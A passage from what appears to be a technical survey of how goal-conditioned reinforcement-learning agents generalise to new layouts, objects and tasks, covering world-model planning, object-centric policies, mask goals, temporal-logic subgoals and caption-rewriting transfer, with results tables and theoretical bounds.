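The hierarchy makes little difference at 25 steps but a large difference at 75. HWM has more weights than the flat planner, but enlarging the flat model to a similar size lowered its success at 50 steps from 55 to 35 per cent. HWM also matched or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the planning time. These tests changed only the length of the task, so their results apply to longer tasks in a known environment. The evidence that HWM helps in unfamiliar layouts is that it beat flat PLDM in new mazes.

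### Models tied to their training room

Search is only as good as the model's predictions. Mesbah and Wu found that these predictions remain much more accurate in unseen rooms when the model receives distances to nearby obstacles instead of global coordinates.

One control experiment changed only the coordinates, by keeping the training room's walls and shifting the whole room sideways by 26 or 39 cells. Every action still had the same effect, but models given global coordinates made larger errors, while those given obstacle distances stayed much more stable. Models given both inputs fell in between when tested in different rooms, so adding obstacle distances didn't stop them from relying on coordinates.

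Learning a representation did not solve the problem either. One of the two methods, TD-MPC, makes its predictions in a learned representation, as PLDM does. Mesbah and Wu trained simple readouts to recover the agent's direction and position within the room from this representation, but the readouts did not always work in other rooms. However, each model had trained in only one room, so nothing in its data showed that the coordinates were irrelevant. The experiments also measured prediction errors, not whether the agents reached their goals.

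In the two-room grid, a few wrong predictions cause planning to fail. A model that observes only positions and was trained in layout A correctly predicts 20 of the 24 shared steps in layout B. But one of its four errors is the step right from S, which it predicts will hit a wall. A perfect search through this model therefore finds only the old route, and the agent gets stuck in the top left cell, as it did under the policy without a planner.

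Planning therefore moves much of the transfer problem into the representation. The agent no longer needs to store routes, but its model still has to receive the walls as input and apply what it learned about them in new places. This is probably an easier problem, because every recorded step is an example for the predictor and the same kinds of steps recur in every maze. Errors are also easier to locate. If a predicted move fails because a door is blocked, the agent can identify the wrong prediction and could correct it before replanning, whereas a value function would need new values for every journey that used the door. Mesbah and Wu suggest using prediction errors to detect that an environment has changed.

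The argument doesn't hold for actions with distant effects. If a switch opens a door across the building, a predictor with small local filters can't link the two in one step. PLDM and HWM also need a picture of the goal, which may not exist for an unfamiliar building. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by planning towards a written description.

### Whether a general agent must contain a world model

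Even model-free agents may learn about their environment's dynamics. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of goals, its policy contains enough information to derive an approximate model of its environment.

These goals go beyond reaching one place. A goal of depth n is a sequence of n conditions to meet in order, and a goal can also offer a choice between sequences. The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

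√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and a transition that happens half the time, goals of depth 51 are enough to estimate the transition's probability to within 0.1.

The proof uses the agent's choices between pairs of goals. Suppose a step on a slippery floor sometimes fails. Both goals require the agent to try the step n times, but one requires at most k successes and the other requires more than k. The agent has to commit to one goal with its first action. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows how often the step succeeds.

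Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of this procedure in an artificial environment with 20 states, and it recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe, and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

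The theorem concerns a model of the environment in which the agent is already competent, so it doesn't imply that the agent will cope with new walls. A perfect agent's policy in layout A encodes that layout, including the wall to the right of S, and this knowledge is out of date in layout B. Richens and colleagues also stress that a policy can encode a model without using it to plan. It is uncertain whether most agents in this literature even have such a model, because the bound gives no guarantee at n = 1, the depth of an ordinary goal such as reaching one place. A second theorem shows that an agent needs no model if it must achieve each goal with its next action.

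*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens et al., 2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. The paper also explains why an ordinary predictive model can fall short. Suppose a door's lock and its warning light always change together. An agent can predict each from the other without knowing which controls which, but those predictions can fail once somebody disconnects the light.

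The first theorem does have a consequence for new mazes if we apply it to one maze at a time. If an agent sees the walls and is competent at these multi-step goals in every maze it meets, its policy must encode each maze's transitions, including those of mazes it has never seen. The network must therefore contain a rule for predicting the effects of actions from a picture of the walls, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. PLDM's predictor learns such a rule directly from recorded steps. HIQL, which reached most nearby goals in new mazes without planning, may have learned part of it indirectly.

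## Describing goals by objects, logic and language

Most of the agents discussed so far receive their goal as coordinates or as a picture. A picture of six blocks looks unlike any picture of three, even if every block is familiar. If the agent instead receives the goal as separate parts, such as one entry per block, a new task can be a new arrangement of parts it already knows. Researchers have tried this with objects, logical formulas and ordinary language.

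### A scene as a set of objects

In *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to push coloured cubes to the positions shown in a goal picture. A pretrained encoder turns each camera picture into a set of 24 "particles". Each particle has ten numbers describing the position, size, depth, transparency and appearance of one small patch of the picture.

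The policy and value networks are transformers that compare each particle in the current picture with the others in that picture, then with those in the goal picture. They use the same weights for every particle, so adding a cube requires no extra weights. The agent also doesn't need to be told which cubes match across the two pictures.

A successor, HECRL, learns from recordings instead of its own trial and error (*Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026). A generative model proposes states that the agent could reach soon. The agent discards those that its value function rates as too far away and heads for the remaining one closest to the goal. The proposed states are also sets of objects, and reaching a typical one requires moving only one or two of the three cubes.

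Both agents trained with three cubes. The table shows how often they got every cube into place with between one and six.

| Cubes | 2024 agent, images | HECRL, exact positions | HECRL, images | HECRL without subgoals, images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 94.0% | 77.0% | 47.8% |
| 3 (training) | 83.8% | 82.5% | 64.3% | 25.0% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 65.3% | 38.3% | 11.5% |
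| 5 | 57.0% | 49.0% | 19.3% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 25.7% | 9.5% | 1.5% |

The 2024 agent only pushed cubes, while HECRL's task also involved picking them up, so the columns don't show which agent is better.

Part of the decline occurs because a trial counts as a success only if every cube is in place, which is harder with more cubes. With three cubes, the 2024 agent placed 94.2 per cent of individual cubes correctly. At that rate, it would have placed all six about 70 per cent of the time if the cubes' outcomes were independent. The rest of the decline, from 70 to 40 per cent, occurred because the agent placed only 82.6 per cent of individual cubes correctly when there were six.

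The 2024 agent's encoder had trained on pictures of six cubes, so the larger number of cubes was new only to the policy. HECRL's encoder had trained on the same three-cube recordings as the rest of the agent. This may be one reason why HECRL's success fell more steeply when it worked from images than when it worked from exact positions.

Haramati, Daniel and Tamar also prove a bound on how errors grow with the number of objects. They assume that the correct value of an action is an average over objects,

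Q\*(s₁, …, s_N, a) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j w_ij v(s_j, a),

where the weight w_ij expresses how much object j matters to object i. This suits tasks in which the agent repeats a similar procedure for each object. Suppose the learned values are accurate to within ε, and the weights to within δ, for up to M objects. With k more objects, the error is at most

3ε + δ (3(M + k) + 2) / (1 − γ),

provided that k is less than M. The bound grows only linearly in k, but it is loose. With M = 3, k = 2 and γ = 0.98, an error of 0.06 in the weights already permits an error of 51 in a value that can't exceed 50. The proof also stops at five cubes for an agent trained on three, so the result with six is purely experimental.

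The number of objects used in training mattered. Agents trained with one or two cubes did much worse when the researchers added just one more, probably because they had little practice with cubes getting in each other's way. The agent trained with three could sort 12 cubes by colour around the three cubes shown in a goal picture, but the researchers didn't report a success rate for this demonstration.

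Besides the encoder, the designers gave the 2024 agent a training reward based on the simulator's exact cube positions. When they calculated the reward from images instead, success with three cubes fell from 92 to 58 per cent.

### Marking the target in the picture

A robot that has to reach one object among several may need much less information about its goal. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a mask to the robot's colour image as a fourth channel. The mask is 1 at pixels that show the target and 0 elsewhere. Because the camera moves with the robot, the system redraws the mask at every step. The policy can learn to steer towards the marked pixels, whatever the object is.

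One study trained two simulated robot arms on 15 everyday objects, such as a banana and a doughnut, and held back five others. In each trial, the arm had to get within 10 centimetres of one object on a cluttered table. It succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time with both the training objects and the held-back ones. An agent that received the target's exact 3D position did almost as well, at about 99 per cent. Agents that received an object number, an encoded text description or a close-up photograph of the target learned poorly even on the training objects.

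The mask can also supply the reward. If it covers a fraction R₀ of the image, the reward is

2 / (1 + e^(−10 R₀)) − 1,

which is 0.24 at 5 per cent coverage and 0.46 at 10 per cent. It rises as the arm approaches, so nobody has to measure the distance to the target. This works only if the camera is on the moving robot.

In a harder task, the arm had to grasp and lift the object. Nine of 11 training runs with masks and mask-based rewards exceeded 90 per cent success, compared with two of 11 with 3D positions and distance-based rewards. The mask reward applied only when the target was between the gripper's fingers, which taught the arm to line up its grasp. This test used the training objects, so it shows that masks help an agent learn but doesn't show whether the skill transfers to new objects.

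### A formula and its automaton

Masks and goal pictures can't easily express an order of events or a place to avoid on the way. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can. Its formulas combine basic statements, such as "the robot is in a blue region", using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and operators about time. F p means that p must be true eventually, G p that it must always be true, and p U q that p must stay true until q becomes true. For example,

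¬(magenta ∨ yellow) U (blue ∧ F green)

tells the robot to stay out of magenta and yellow until it reaches blue, and to reach green after that.

A standard algorithm converts such a formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with rules for moving between them. The automaton for this formula starts in a waiting stage. Entering blue moves it to a second stage, while entering magenta or yellow moves it to a dead end, where the task can no longer succeed. In the second stage, no region is forbidden, and entering green completes the task.

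GenZ-LTL, the method in *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025), searches the automaton for paths that satisfy the formula. Each step along such a path gives the agent something to reach, and each step that leaves every such path gives it something to avoid. Here the result is "reach blue, avoid magenta and yellow", followed by "reach green". For tasks that never end, such as visiting blue and green again and again, the method searches for a loop that the agent can repeat forever.

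### One subgoal at a time

An earlier method, *DeepLTL* (2024), gives its policy the whole sequence of remaining subgoals. This lets the policy prepare for later steps, but a long formula can produce a sequence unlike any in training. GenZ-LTL's policy receives only the current subgoal. Guo and colleagues train it on randomly chosen subgoals, so a 12-step formula becomes a series of 12 problems like those in training.

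They also simplify what the agent observes. Their simulated robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour, which takes readings in many directions. For a given subgoal, the policy receives the distances to the region it must reach and, for each direction, the distance to the nearest forbidden region. "Reach blue, avoid green" then becomes the same problem as "reach yellow, avoid magenta". As with the masks, the policy needs the target's location but not its identity.

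GenZ-LTL treats the regions to avoid as a strict constraint. With ordinary rewards, a policy may accept some risk of entering one if the route is faster. GenZ-LTL therefore learns a second value,

V_h(s) = max over t of h(s_t),

where h is positive inside a forbidden region and zero or negative outside. Because V_h records the worst moment of the journey, reaching the target quickly can't offset a violation. If several subgoals would advance the task, the agent uses both values to choose between them.

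The tests used formulas that the agents had not seen in training. One environment is a grid of randomly placed letters, and the other is an arena with randomly placed coloured regions. Two earlier methods, LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings, encode the whole remaining task for the policy. LTL2Action encodes it as a formula, and RAD-embeddings encodes it as an automaton.

| Test formulas | LTL2Action | RAD-embeddings | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
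| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters, from earlier work | 62% | 90% | 87% | 98% |
| Letters, more complex | 24% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
| Regions, from earlier work | 57% | 94% | 91% | 99% |
| Regions, more complex | 12% | 70% | 87% | 98% |

GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden region in at most about 1 per cent of runs. Its advantage was larger on endless tasks. When the robot had to keep visiting blue and green regions without entering yellow or magenta ones, GenZ-LTL completed 55 rounds on average and entered a forbidden region in 7 per cent of runs. DeepLTL completed 30 rounds and entered one in 39 per cent.

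An agent that ignores later subgoals can fail to complete a task. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-step task in which one way of completing the first step takes the agent into a room that locks behind it. An agent that considers only the first step may walk in and never complete the second. The paper's policy can take later subgoals into account. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a solution because it ignores later subgoals.

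Their results also contain a milder sign of the problem. On the region formulas from earlier work, DeepLTL's successful runs took 220 steps on average, compared with 255 for GenZ-LTL. But GenZ-LTL was faster on the more complex formulas, averaging 409 steps to DeepLTL's 505. Seeing later subgoals seems to help as long as the sequence resembles those in training. One possible compromise is to give the policy a small, fixed number of subgoals, since Serris and colleagues' car needed its next two to take corners.

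GenZ-LTL can abandon a subgoal that proves impossible. In one test, the robot could finish either by standing in the blue and green regions at once or by reaching the magenta region. The blue and green regions were closer but didn't overlap, so the first option was impossible. Other methods got stuck trying to reach both, while GenZ-LTL switched to the magenta region after a time limit.

### Redescribing a new task as an old one

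Logic requires somebody to list the basic statements in advance. Language can also relate an unfamiliar object to a familiar one. Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *ASPECT*, start with a policy that has learned a single task, such as picking up a blue box and avoiding a green ball in a simulated 3D room. To make it pick up a yellow toy duck instead, they change what it sees:

1. A captioning program describes the current view, including each object's distance and direction.
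2. A language model receives this caption along with descriptions of the old and new tasks. It rewrites the caption in terms of the old task, so the duck becomes a blue box at the same distance and angle.
3. An image generator redraws the view from the new caption. It takes the spatial arrangement from the original picture through an encoding trained to exclude whatever the caption already covers.
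4. The old policy chooses an action from the redrawn picture.

The table shows how many times out of ten the agent picked up the right object in the 3D room. The fine-tuned agent had 20,000 steps of practice on the new task, while ASPECT had none.

| New task | Original policy | Fine-tuned policy | ASPECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a duck | 2.8 | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| The same, with new floor and walls | 3.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
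| Pick up a duck, avoid the blue box | 2.8 | 5.6 | 8.4 |

With enough practice, fine-tuned policies did better than ASPECT, at between 9.2 and 10 out of ten.

The task in the last row also tests for goal misgeneralisation. The original policy picked up the blue box 8.2 times out of ten, because it was still pursuing its old goal. ASPECT picked it up 0.2 times out of ten, because the language model had relabelled the blue box as a green ball, which the policy already avoided.

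Palattuparambil and colleagues prove that a perfect translation preserves the policy's performance if the two tasks have the same rewards and dynamics once the objects are renamed. This condition holds for a duck that the agent picks up in the same way as a box, but not for a duck that runs away, however well the language model renames it.

### The part that recognises things

These methods simplify the policy's task by using another component to recognise objects or events, but that component must also work in the new environment. When Haramati, Daniel and Tamar changed the cubes themselves, much of the outcome depended on the encoder.

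| Change to the objects | Success with three objects |
| --- | --- |
| None | 92% |
| Star-shaped | 90% |
| Ten times the mass | 88% |
| Twice as long | 40% |
| Twice as long and twice as wide | 3% |
| Colours new to the policy but not the encoder | 38% |
| Colours new to both | 55% |

The encoder represented stars as cubes, which did little harm because the arm pushes both similarly. It represented longer blocks as several cubes stuck together, which gave the policy poor information about how they would turn. It also mapped each unfamiliar colour to the nearest familiar one, so two different blocks could look the same.

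Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, measured the encoder's influence more directly. Their latent world model represents a scene as a set of "slots", ideally one per object. They kept the planner and the type of prediction network fixed and varied only how well the encoder separated the objects. In a block-pushing task, success rose with the quality of the separation (correlation 0.96) until the objects were well separated, after which further improvement made little difference.

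However, the agent's robustness may have come from pretrained image features rather than from dividing the scene into objects. When colours changed, the slot-based model did best, but DINO-WM, which uses similar pretrained features without slots, did nearly as well. A model that learned its features from scratch did much worse. All three failed when an object's shape changed, because a different shape moves differently when the agent pushes it. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) partly supports using objects. In its test, models answered questions about pictures. Object-based encoders did better on the harder new combinations, but ordinary encoders could match them given enough varied data.

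The mask experiments also depend on recognising the object. The 99.9 per cent success rate comes from simulation, where the program can draw the mask from the object's known position. When Shahriar and colleagues compared two pretrained detectors on a real arm, the agent learned much better with one than the other.

In logic-based methods, a labelling function outputs which statements are true in each state. Guo and colleagues assume that this function is known and correct, as do Jackermeier and colleagues. If it labelled a magenta region as blue, the automaton would move to the wrong stage.

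*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns the labels from images instead. The agent knows the formula but is told only whether it succeeded or failed. If the task was to visit an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order, success implies that the last image shows the agent at the door. After many such tasks, the agent can work out what each object looks like. It performed almost as well on unseen formulas as an agent given the true labels, but the tests used the same kinds of images and the same dynamics as training.

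ASPECT's captions come from the simulator's record of each object's type and position. Palattuparambil and colleagues also tried captions from a model that can interpret images, and success stayed about the same, at 8.6 out of ten for the duck. But that model still received the objects' types and positions, and the researchers had inaccurate captions rewritten, so neither test shows whether the method would work with a camera alone.

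### New arrangements without new walls

None of these experiments moved an interior wall. The cube-pushing agents worked on an open table, although the cubes' positions varied. Shahriar and colleagues' robot arms had a clear path to the target, and their mobile robot drove around an empty square arena. ASPECT's new floors and walls changed the room's appearance but not where the agent could go.

The GenZ-LTL experiments came closest to testing new layouts. The coloured regions were in different positions each episode, and the forbidden ones acted as obstacles. Guo and colleagues also made the regions smaller or larger than usual and varied the number of each colour from one to five. Every method did worse when there were more or larger regions to avoid, but GenZ-LTL kept the highest success rate. In another test, they placed a forbidden region between the robot and its target. The robot could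 detect all these regions with its sensors and go around them, and it never had to find its way out of a dead end or through a distant door.

A description in terms of parts can still transfer some of a route from one layout to another. In the two-room grid, "reach the door, then reach the bottom right cell" is correct in both layouts, whereas "reach the top middle cell" is correct only in A. The agent would need a labelling function that recognises the door in either place and a low-level policy that can get there. Someone also has to know that the route goes through a door. In a building with ten doors, the instruction would have to specify which ones to use, and choosing them requires a map or a planner.
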